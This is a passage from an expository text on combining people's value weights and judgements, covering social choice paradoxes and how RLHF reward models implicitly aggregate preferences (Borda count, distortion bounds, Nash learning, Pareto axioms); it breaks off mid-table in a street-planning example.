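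### Which rules can overrule everyone

Let $w_{ij}$ be person *i*'s weight on value *j* and $g_{ij}$ the person's judgement of the option on that value. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,g_{ij}=\sum_j \bar w_j\,\bar g_j+\sum_j \mathrm{cov}(w_j,g_j)$$

The left side is the average of people's totals. The first term on the right is the total that the averaged value system gives. The covariance is positive if people who give a value more weight also judge the option more favourably on it, and negative if they judge it more harshly. Iris and Jack each judge the plan harshly on the value they care about most, so the covariance is −0.24 for each value. Adding both covariances to +0.40 gives −0.08.

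If everyone makes the same judgements, or everyone has the same value weights, the covariances are zero and averaging cannot reverse a unanimous verdict. A team that has estimated each person's weights and judgements can calculate the covariances and see how far the two methods differ.

Changing *p* does not solve the problem. With two people who count equally, every *p* above 1 gives the same midpoints as the average. At *p* = 1, any number between Iris's and Jack's is equally good, so the result is undetermined until a third person joins. Suppose Kim gives each value a weight of 0.5 and judges the plan at +0.4 for safety and −0.5 for freedom. Her total is −0.05, so she rejects it too. The utilitarian consensus, which uses the medians, now gives the plan +0.10, and the egalitarian one gives it +0.325. Every *p* in between also leads the group to accept a plan that all three reject.

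No rule that treats people alike and combines weights separately from judgements can always respect unanimity. Suppose Iris and Jack keep their weights but swap judgements. Each now scores the plan at 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.88, so both accept it. But the rule receives the same two sets of weights and the same two sets of judgements as before, with no information about which belong together. It must therefore return the same decision in both cases, and in one of them that decision contradicts their shared verdict.

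Unequal person weights avoid the conflict only in extreme cases. If Iris counts for α and Jack for 1 − α, the averaged value system gives the plan a score of −0.08 + 1.92α(1 − α). The group rejects the plan only if one person has more than about 95.6 per cent of the weight.

Dividing the work between different people can make the conflict worse. If Iris alone sets the value weights and Jack alone makes the judgements, the group's total is +0.88. The same problem can arise in consultations where citizens choose the priorities and experts assess the options. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in which an extra "yes" on one question never counts against the option. If separate groups of experts decide different questions, their combined answers can contradict everyone's view of the outcome.

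### The doctrinal paradox

Legal scholars found a similar problem, which they called the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One of three judges accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that there was a breach. A majority accepts each point, but only one judge considers the defendant liable. The court's decision therefore depends on whether the judges vote on each point or directly on liability.

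*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which everyone rejects the conclusion. The owner-employees of a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
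|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. They consider groups that have to answer yes or no to at least two basic propositions, *P* and *Q*, as well as to "*P* and *Q*" and its negation. The aggregation rule has to meet three conditions:

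- It works for every combination of answers that people could consistently give.
- It treats people alike.
- It treats propositions alike, so that if the same people accept two propositions, the group gives the same answer to both.

No such rule always produces a set of group answers that is complete, consistent and includes everything it implies. The proof uses the pattern from the court. Since the rule treats people and propositions alike, the group's answer to a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. With three people, *P*, *Q* and "not both" each have two supporters, so the group has to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", which implies the *P* it rejected. For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add pairs of people, where one person in each pair accepts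 both propositions and the other accepts neither. For even groups, they arrange a tie between "*P* and *Q*" and its negation, so the rule has to accept both or neither.

A group can escape the theorem by voting only on the premises and deriving its conclusion from them, which drops the requirement to treat all propositions alike. Combining weights and judgements before scoring an option is a numerical version of the same approach. Both methods let the group publish reasons that support its decision, but both sometimes overrule every member. List and Pettit point out that people may also disagree about which propositions are the premises. For example, Jack bases his judgement of safety on his beliefs about speeds and injuries, and combining the members' beliefs about those first could give a different result.

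Nehring considers overruling a unanimous verdict much harder to justify than overruling a majority, at least when people decide about their own interests. He also analyses cases where an option passes if it meets a minimum number of criteria, more than one but fewer than all. He shows that with three criteria, majority voting on each criterion never contradicts a unanimous verdict, but with four or more, every rule that decides each criterion separately can contradict one, unless it makes one person a dictator.

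Some rules avoid this by using all the answers together. One chooses the set of group answers whose least popular answer has the most support. In Nehring's example with seven judges, two change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care. This changes the panel's finding on negligence, although no judge has changed their mind about negligence, and the panel would find that hard to explain to the defendant.

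When the answers are numbers, whether the problem occurs depends on how the decision follows from them, as *A Quantitative Discursive Dilemma* (2007) found for rules that determine each number separately. In *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy*, Claussen and Røisland (2010) studied boards that decide by majority vote and found that the problem can occur if members disagree about at least two premises, or if raising a number can move the decision first one way and then the other. Neither condition holds for Ana, Ben and Cleo, who differ only in how they divide their weight between safety and freedom. Their median weight leads to the limit that most of them prefer.

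### Combining beliefs and tastes

Economists studied a similar question about decisions under uncertainty. In the standard theory, a person has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and tastes, expressed as utilities, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could do the same under these conditions:

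- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its tastes only on its members' tastes.
- If everyone agrees on a probability, the group adopts it.
- The group never chooses an option if everyone prefers another one.

They proved that the group's beliefs must then match those of a single member. An example with two people shows why. Ana wants a quiet street and Ben wants a fast one. Ana is 90 per cent sure that closing a side road would make the street quiet, while Ben is 90 per cent sure that it would make the street fast. The council could instead draw lots, with a 40 per cent chance of a quiet street and a 60 per cent chance of a fast one. Both prefer closing the road, because each thinks it is more likely than the draw to give them what they want.

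If the group averages their beliefs, it gives the closure a 50 per cent chance of making the street quiet. Drawing lots gives a 40 per cent chance, so the group can agree with Ana and Ben only if it prefers a quiet street. If the lots instead give a 60 per cent chance of a quiet street, Ana and Ben still both prefer the closure, but the group can agree with them only if it prefers a fast street, which contradicts the first case. The same contradiction arises for any group probability between 10 and 90 per cent. Probabilities outside that range can make the group disagree with Ana and Ben when they both want the same kind of street, so the group has to adopt either Ana's probability or Ben's.

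A similar conclusion holds even when beliefs and tastes need not be combined separately, as Mongin (1995) showed in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. He assumed only that the group's preferences obey the same axioms of rational choice as its members' and respect unanimity. If the group must prefer an option whenever all its members strictly prefer it, then its probabilities or its utilities must match those of one member. If it must also be indifferent when all its members are, and prefer an option when some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent, no solution exists. Both results assume that members differ enough in their beliefs and tastes, and other solutions may exist when they do not.

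The side-road example shows that joint design alone does not remove the contradiction. The contradiction arises for any group that has one probability for a quiet street and one preference between quiet and fast, even if the group chose both after seeing all of Ana's and Ben's beliefs and tastes.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The main reply is that a group should not always respect unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which means death. Each would therefore want to fight if he thought his chance of winning was more than 5/6, and each believes it is at least 85 per cent. They both prefer the duel, but only because at least one of them is wrong about his chances.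 If society averages their utilities, the death of either man counts as −2, so it rejects the duel whatever probabilities it uses. Separate averaging overrules everyone here too, but most people would probably think it gives the better answer.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people agree about what to do but not about why. He argues that preferences alone give an outside decision-maker no reason to act, so the justification must come from the reasons behind them. When those reasons conflict, the decision-maker needs a way to choose between them, which unanimity does not provide. But spurious unanimity doesn't show that the shared preference is wrong. Gilboa and his co-authors similarly say only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel.

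They therefore limit the unanimity condition to options for which everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this restricted Pareto condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a linear combination of people's probabilities and its utilities are a linear combination of people's utilities. The proof assumes that everyone, including society, maximises expected utility, and that events can be divided into ever less probable ones.

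The proof begins with an event that everyone considers 50 per cent likely. Each person is therefore indifferent between getting *x* if it happens and *y* if it doesn't, and getting *y* if it happens and *x* if it doesn't. Society must then be indifferent too, so if it prefers one of the two outcomes, it must also consider the event 50 per cent likely. Because events can be divided finely, this requirement is enough to make society's probabilities a linear combination of everyone's. Once people agree on the probabilities, an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that society's utilities are also a linear combination of everyone's.

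The theorem permits separate averaging, but without further conditions it does not require the weights to be equal or even positive. It also allows different weights for beliefs and tastes. A group could give an engineer more influence over the probability of an accident without giving her more influence over how much accidents matter.

A similar result holds for people who share tastes but not beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes earlier work by Danan and colleagues, who required society to follow unanimity only when people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes. Tastes then combine in a utilitarian way, and each probability that society considers possible is a weighted average of probabilities that its members consider possible.

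Agreement on probabilities can also be misleading, as Mongin shows with an urn in which most balls are black and a few, say 10 per cent, are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both happen to draw a white ball. Each thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other did too, so both think that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone who hears both opinions and knows how they were formed can work out that each person saw a white ball, so the number is certainly even. Averaging the opinions would leave the group's probability of an even number at 10 per cent, whereas the two people would correct themselves if they told each other their opinions. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance" and points out that the restricted Pareto condition can require society to follow such an agreement.

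The restricted condition may also exclude too much, because it applies only if people actually agree on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require only that some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. The duel fails this test, since no single probability gives both men a good chance of winning. Iris and Jack's rejection passes it if their judgements count as beliefs, because both would still reject the plan if they both thought it would slightly reduce safety and freedom. More generally, people who give positive weights to the same values will all reject an option that is bad on every value. The test therefore excludes a unanimous rejection only if some known fact rules out such judgements, for example if more freedom on the street always means less safety.

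### Facts and meanings in a judgement

Whether a group should overrule Iris and Jack depends on what their judgements are about. If they disagree about how many people would be injured, at least one of them is wrong, and their agreement resembles the duel. The result of going ahead with the plan would then depend on who is right:

| Correct judgements | Safety | Freedom | Iris's total | Jack's total |
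|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris's | −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.08 | +0.88 |
| Jack's | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.88 | −0.08 |
| Each person's on the value they weight more | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Each person's on the value they weight less | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The plan has a positive combined total in three of the four cases. Rejecting it is right for both of them only if Iris is right about safety and Jack is right about freedom. That is possible because people may learn more about what they care about, but they may also worry too much about it.

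Judgements can also express what a value means to someone, as with security and gun control. Lera Leri et al. give the example of funerals, where Western cultures see wearing black as a sign of respect, while Asian cultures favour white. Evidence about clothes would not show either side to be mistaken.

Mongin would call some agreements spurious even when nobody disputes the facts. In his example, a bridge to a richer country would certainly destroy a traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. One group wants only the first effect and another wants only the second, but each wants its effect enough to accept both. He thinks their agreement gives an outside decision-maker no reason to build the bridge. This seems too strict when the decision affects only the people who agree. Buyers and sellers also agree for different reasons, and Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler note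 that people commonly accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong.

Nehring argues that unanimity is compelling when people decide about their own interests, but weak when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. On this view, Iris and Jack's verdict should count for more if they are choosing for their own street than if they are on a panel choosing for someone else's.

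A designer who wants to respect verdicts but still publish a consensus value system can average the weights as before and combine the judgements with this formula:

$$\bar g_j=\frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\,g_{ij}}{\sum_i w_{ij}}$$

Each person's judgement on a value then counts in proportion to how much they care about that value. For Iris and Jack, this gives −0.08 on both safety and freedom, and a total of −0.08. For any option, the total equals the average of people's own totals, so the group cannot reject what everyone accepts or accept what everyone rejects. Unlike minimal decision divergence, the formula doesn't require a search for the consensus that leads to the most similar decisions. Mongin's theorem doesn't rule out the formula, because a probability has to stay the same whatever is at stake, whereas a value system has a separate judgement for each value.

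The formula gives Iris nine times as much influence as Jack over the group's judgement of safety. This may be reasonable if the question is what safety means to the people who care about it, but it is hard to defend if the question is how many people would be injured, because caring about injuries does not make Iris's forecast nine times as reliable.

Most judgements probably contain both parts, so designers could ask about each separately. Iris and Jack could each say how many injuries they expect, compare their evidence, and agree on a forecast with an engineer's help. Each would then judge the plan using the shared forecast and their own understanding of safety, and the group would combine their verdicts. If the new evidence led both of them to judge the plan at +0.4 on each value, both would accept it and the group would not have to overrule either. If both still rejected it, their agreement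 would no longer depend on contradictory forecasts.

This requires the estimation team to know, before it writes the questions, which parts of a judgement the group will combine. Some cases will still be disputed. Jack may accept that the new street would cause no more injuries than the old one, while Iris replies that a street isn't safe if parents are afraid to let their children walk there alone.

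## Reward models that merge the steps unintentionally

Fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons also combines their preferences, as the pooled fit for Ana and Ben showed. Chatbot developers do this, often without treating the fit as a group decision, when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to all the comparisons. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, penalizing it for moving too far from the model they started with.

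Suppose users compare two answers, X and Y, and everyone's decisiveness is 5. A person who gives one answer a utility of 1 and the other 0 then picks the one they value more 99.3 per cent of the time.

| Share of users | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 | 0 | 81.8% |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Everyone (average) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 57.4% |

Y has the higher average utility, but X wins 57.4 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted reward is about 0.30 higher for X. If the language model starts out giving both answers equally often, training with a strength of 10 makes it give X about 95 per cent of the time. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 57.4 per cent more precise.

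This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve is steep for small differences in utility and flat for large ones. A difference of 0.3 moves a person's chance of choosing X 32 percentage points away from 50 per cent, while a difference of 1 moves it only 49 points. Per unit of utility, the mild preference counts about twice as much as the strong one. If everyone chose less consistently, with decisiveness below about 2.6, the curve would be straight enough for Y, the better answer, to win the pooled comparisons.

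The example assumes that utilities are comparable between people and that everyone is equally decisive, and preference comparisons alone cannot establish either assumption. Someone who rejects comparing utilities between people could still defend X because 70 per cent of users prefer it. That is a respectable reason, but it relies on majority rule, which a pooled fit does not follow either when there are more than two options.

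### The Borda count inside the fit

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. They prove that a reward model fitted to such answers ranks options by their Borda count, provided that it can give each option any reward and that the pairs are drawn at random. An option's Borda count here is the chance that a randomly chosen user prefers it to another randomly drawn option.

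The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. At the best fit, a small change in the reward of option *y* cannot improve the match with the data, so the share of comparisons that the model expects *y* to win must equal the share it actually wins:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]$$

Here *z* is a randomly drawn option and *r* is the fitted reward. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so an option with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

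In the earlier group, 55 people rank three options A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. If everyone answers consistently, the fit therefore gives B the highest reward, although a majority prefers A. But according to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects treat disagreement as noise and replace the answers on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting. A then wins both of its comparisons and comes first. This preprocessing changes the rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

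The Borda count has merits, including its tolerance of prediction errors, and it sometimes agrees with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings match if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option, except for some unusual distributions. The rankings differ for X and Y because users disagree much more about Y than about X.

A Borda score also depends on which other options people see. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user. The first type gives three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5 against 4.5 for the first. When the third answer makes up 2 per cent of the answers in the comparisons, the pooled fit also scores the second answer highest.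 At 4 per cent it scores the first highest, because the first beats the third more often than the second does. A language model that produces many paraphrases of one answer can cause the same kind of shift.

Shirali and colleagues tested how common this is using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated political groups as types of user and estimated how much each group liked each response. Changing how often each response appeared in the simulated comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20 per cent) and the top response for 136. These estimates come from survey answers, not chatbot ratings, so the figures show only that the problem can arise without contrived preferences.

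Pooling comparisons can also merge different values rather than different people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons rank answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They fitted reward models to each half and to both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
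|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard fit | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious use of a fitted distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the standard fit to both halves, the mixture of comparisons acts as value weights, although nobody set it for that purpose. For the last row, the researchers fitted a range of possible utilities for each answer and scored the answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that do well on one value and badly on the other. This is a small case of joint design, because the estimation step passes the disagreement on to the decision rule, which uses it. The gain came from using the low end of the range, since the same model did worse than the standard fit on jailbreaks (32.1 per cent) when the researchers used its average scores.

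### How much average utility the fit can lose

X's average utility of 0.21 is 70 per cent of what Y would have achieved. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad such a loss can become. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the system that the method produces, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data:

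$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\frac{\max_{\pi}\ \text{average utility of }\pi}{\text{average utility of the trained system}}$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is ever lost, and the case of X and Y has a ratio of 0.30/0.21, or 1.43. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same decisiveness *b*. Most of their bounds use the quantity

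$$c(b)=\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

This ratio is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at zero divided by its average slope between zero and the largest possible difference. It measures how much more a very mild preference can count, per unit of utility, than the strongest one. At *b* = 5 it is 2.53.

If nothing limits how far training can move the language model, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then always greater than $c(b)$ and at most $c(b)^2$, which is 6.4 at *b* = 5. For large *b*, the distortion is at least about *b*, roughly twice $c(b)$.

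Nash learning from human feedback achieves $c(b)$ exactly. This method skips the reward model and works with the share of comparisons that each answer wins against each other answer. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is an equilibrium of a game between two players who each choose an answer. Such a policy $\pi$ must win at least half its comparisons against the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. Because the Bradley-Terry curve stays between two straight lines, Gölz and colleagues can turn this into a statement about utility:

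$$0\le P(\pi\succ\pi^*)-\tfrac12\le b\,\big(L\,\bar u(\pi)-\ell\,\bar u(\pi^*)\big)$$

Here $\bar u$ is average utility, *L* is the curve's slope at zero and $\ell$ is its average slope. Rearranging gives $\bar u(\pi^*)/\bar u(\pi)\le L/\ell=c(b)$. RLHF loses more because it compares the winner with the best answer only through their results against other answers.

Nash learning would not help the users in the first example, because with only X and Y available it also always chooses X, which wins 57.4 per cent of comparisons. Its advantage is a better guarantee across all populations, but the guarantee concerns only the average over users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups. Training a separate policy for every combination of overlapping groups would restore the guarantee, but ten groups could require 1,024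 policies, each trained on a fraction of the data.

No method can do better than $c(b)$ in every population if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose there are many options and *b* is 5. About one user in five gives option A a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The remaining users give A a utility of 0 and every other option 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20, and every other option's is 0.08. Yet A wins half its comparisons, because its few strong supporters exactly balance its many mild opponents. All the other pairs are ties, so every comparison is a fair coin toss, and the data would look the same if another option were in A's place. No method can do better than picking at random, which with many options will nearly always select one whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower than A's.

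Developers can recover the information if they know which answers came from the same person. Assuming that a person's errors are independent, a user who compares A with two other options will choose A both times in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for any other option. This helps only if the method uses the link between a person's answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each user makes, the same bound still applies to any rule that largely avoids an option that loses to all the others. Such rules include RLHF and Nash learning. If A had very slightly more opponents, it would narrowly lose every comparison and these rules would reject it, although it would still have by far the highest average.

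### When training has to stay near the starting model

Developers limit how far training can move a language model, because a model trained only to maximize reward may exploit errors in the reward model. Gölz and colleagues show that this limit can make the loss from mistaken rewards much larger, though one might expect it to reduce that loss.

A simplified version of their proof uses three answers, P, Q and R, with *b* = 5:

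| Share of users | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose the compared responses came from an older model that gave R 98 per cent of the time and P and Q 1 per cent each. Nearly all the evidence about P and Q then comes from comparisons with R. Q wins 5.6 per cent of the time against R and P wins 4.2 per cent, because the small group that likes Q likes it very much. Q therefore gets a higher reward than P, although P wins 69 per cent of their direct comparisons.

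This would be harmless if the system could give R, which has the highest reward. But suppose the new starting model never gives R and gives P and Q equally often. The limit then rules out R but lets the system choose freely between P and Q, so it chooses Q and gets 0.05 instead of 0.19. The worst loss of this kind grows exponentially with *b*. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound.

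Nash learning keeps its guarantee of $c(b)$ because it compares only policies that the limit allows. In the example, P beats Q, so Nash learning chooses P. RLHF's failure here depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and those the starting model gives. Drawing the comparisons from the starting model would remove the mismatch, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion could then be.

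### Keeping track of who answered

Even two answers from the same person can improve the fit. Let $\Delta$ be a person's difference in utility between two answers, multiplied by their decisiveness, and let $\sigma$ be the Bradley-Terry curve. The standard fit treats the share of wins as if it were $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$, the curve at the average difference. Shirali and colleagues add a term for disagreement:

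$$P(X\succ Y)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

For X and Y, the average difference is −0.45 and the variance is 8.9. The standard formula predicts that X wins 39 per cent of comparisons, while the corrected one predicts 62 per cent, much closer to the true 57. A fit that includes the second term can therefore represent an answer that wins most comparisons but has the lower average utility.

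Developers cannot estimate the variance between users from anonymous comparisons with any of the usual methods. If each person gives two answers, developers can estimate it from how much more often those answers agree than answers from different people do. In a small simulation with three types of user, the standard method favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected method moved towards the options with the highest average utility. The correction is approximate, so it reduces the error without removing it.

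More information brings a different difficulty. Suppose that representatives of every type of user judge each pair of answers, and that the types are equally common. Shirali and colleagues studied direct methods, which train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They found a way for such methods to recover the policy that is best for average utility, given enough data. It uses only the cases in which all the representatives agree, because then the odds multiply:

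$$\frac{P(\text{all choose }X)}{P(\text{all choose }Y)}=e^{\sum_i\Delta_i}$$

The sum in the exponent is the total difference in utility, which is what a utilitarian needs. For a panel of ten with seven mild supporters of X and three strong supporters of Y, the sum is 7 × 1.5 − 3 × 5 = −4.5, so unanimous panels choose Y about 90 times as often as X. But the developers would need about 150,000 panels, or 1.5 million individual answers, to find one that is unanimous.

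A cleverer formula of the same kind cannot avoid this waste. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any direct method that is consistent (certain to find the right policy with enough data) has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter language model and three simulated types, the consistent method raised agreement with the true average from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. But the researchers kept drawing answers for each pair until the types agreed, so the method used more answers than the standard one did, and the experiment does not show how much discarding comparisons hurts accuracy.

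Their practical solution is to separate the steps again. Developers can learn a reward model for each type, average the models, and use the average to relabel the comparisons before training. This is consistent and uses all the data, but it requires storing several models. Merging the steps is wasteful here, which counts against the idea that doing everything in one optimisation is always better.

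Aggregation still requires care when a system estimates each person's utilities separately. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies a setting where each person judges the same pair several times, so that a system can estimate their utilities and then average them. If the system restricts each estimate to the possible range, its estimate for someone with the largest possible preference can only err downward. These errors don't cancel in the average, and the number of repetitions needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ now stands for the smallest gap in average utility. Aiyer and Shao reduce this to the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ by adjusting the estimates before averaging them, and they prove that no method can do better. An adjusted estimate can lie outside the possible range,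 so it may describe the person less accurately even though it improves the average. An estimation team that tested only individual accuracy would have no reason to make this adjustment.

One of their corrections leaves the estimates unrestricted and replaces the logarithms in the usual formula with harmonic sums such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. In the case of X and Y, it needs 21 answers per person before its expected result favours Y, whereas the simple average needs only 8, so a better worst-case guarantee doesn't mean better results in every case. In current practice, people give far fewer answers than either method needs here. Aiyer and Shao mention a dataset from a public chatbot leaderboard with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three votes each. The method also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it.

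### Rewards that contradict everyone

The Borda result assumes that each option can have any reward. A real reward model has to score answers nobody has compared, so it computes the reward from features of the answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, meets two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred one gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences form a ranking that some weighted sum can produce, the rewards follow that ranking.

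The standard fit can violate both, as can any fit that minimises a penalty of the same general shape. Suppose two thirds of the annotators give detail a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2, while the rest dislike detail (−1) and ignore accuracy. Each of them judges every pair of these four answers:

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Utility, two thirds | Utility, one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
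| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, but C gets the higher reward. The fitted model has only two weights, about 0.33 for detail and 0.20 for accuracy. Comparisons between answers that are far apart mostly determine these weights, and the comparison between C and C′ barely affects them.

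The weights that produce the 0.002 difference between near-identical answers also apply to every new answer, where they can cause larger errors. If one answer has 1 point less detail than another and 0.75 points more accuracy, both groups clearly prefer it, but the reward model scores it 0.18 lower. The error also depends on the data. If C′ had been ten times further from C in the same direction, the fit would have ranked both pairs correctly.

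*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) examines two possible remedies, a more flexible reward model and better data. A more flexible model does not guarantee Pareto optimality by itself, because violations can persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. The proofs do not cover deeper networks. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Pareto optimality returns under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two answers in every comparison are the same distance apart, but majority consistency can still fail.

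Designers can also include the conditions when fitting the reward model. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a correction to each answer's weighted sum and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy both conditions. The corrections work only for answers in the data, since a new answer has none. A second version therefore also penalises the weighted sum itself for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences. On data from real deliberations, its weighted sum had 16 per cent fewer violations than the standard fit, so most remained.

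### Which rules the data leave possible

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions, provided that a weighted sum can represent each person's ranking. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the option with the most majority wins among those that a weighted sum could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Applying it therefore requires a record of which preferences are unanimous. If the developers have stored only the majority's answer for each pair, they can't distinguish a vote of 51 to 49 from a vote of 100 to 0. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only majority answers and returns a weighted sum.

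Storing answers without each person's identity preserves unanimity but rules out any method that reliably finds the highest average utility. Linking each person's answers makes a utilitarian rule possible if the designers also accept a common scale, but it does not make every other rule possible. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum plus a constant is the only way to combine people's utilities that gives the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. An egalitarian rule fails this test because comparisons don't determine each person's zero point. A team that wants to protect the worst-off user therefore has to decide, before the annotators begin, to collect something besides comparisons, such as ratings against a fixed standard that it is willing to treat as the same for everyone.

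## Learning meanings, weights and groups in one model

Unlike a pooled reward model, the 2025 method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues deliberately merges the steps and records what people value and how they differ. It jointly fits the shared judgement functions, several sets of value weights, and the assignment of each person to a set, so that people with the same weights form a group.

The method needs more data than an ordinary reward model. For a pair of options, each person states which one they prefer overall and also which one does better on each value alone. The fitting then goes as follows:

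1. The designers set a maximum number of groups. The program starts with random judgement functions and weights.
2. It assigns each person to the group whose value system predicts most of that person's overall choices.
3. It adjusts the weights and the shared judgement functions to predict the choices better and to keep the groups' value systems apart.
4. If the judgement functions start to contradict people's answers about a value, it raises the penalty for errors on that value.
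5. It returns to step 2 and repeats.

This alternation can get stuck in a mediocre solution. The program therefore stores several candidates and occasionally makes random changes, such as adding or removing a group.

### A society of four

Three measures describe how good a solution is. Let $d_i$ be the share of person *i*'s comparisons that a function orders differently from the person:

$$\text{coherence}(v)=1-\frac1n\sum_i d_i(g_v)$$

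$$\text{representativeness}=1-\frac1n\sum_i d_i(W_{\beta(i)})$$

$$\text{conciseness}=\min_{k\neq l} d(W_k,W_l)$$

Here $g_v$ is the shared judgement function for value *v*, $W_k$ is the value system of group *k*, and $\beta(i)$ is person *i*'s group. In the last formula, *d* is the share of comparisons on which two groups' value systems disagree, so conciseness is low if any two groups have nearly the same value system.

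Suppose four residents each rank three plans for a street: barriers between cars and pedestrians, a few crossings, and an open street with neither.

| | Safety | Freedom | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | barriers, crossings, open | open, crossings, barriers | barriers, crossings, open |
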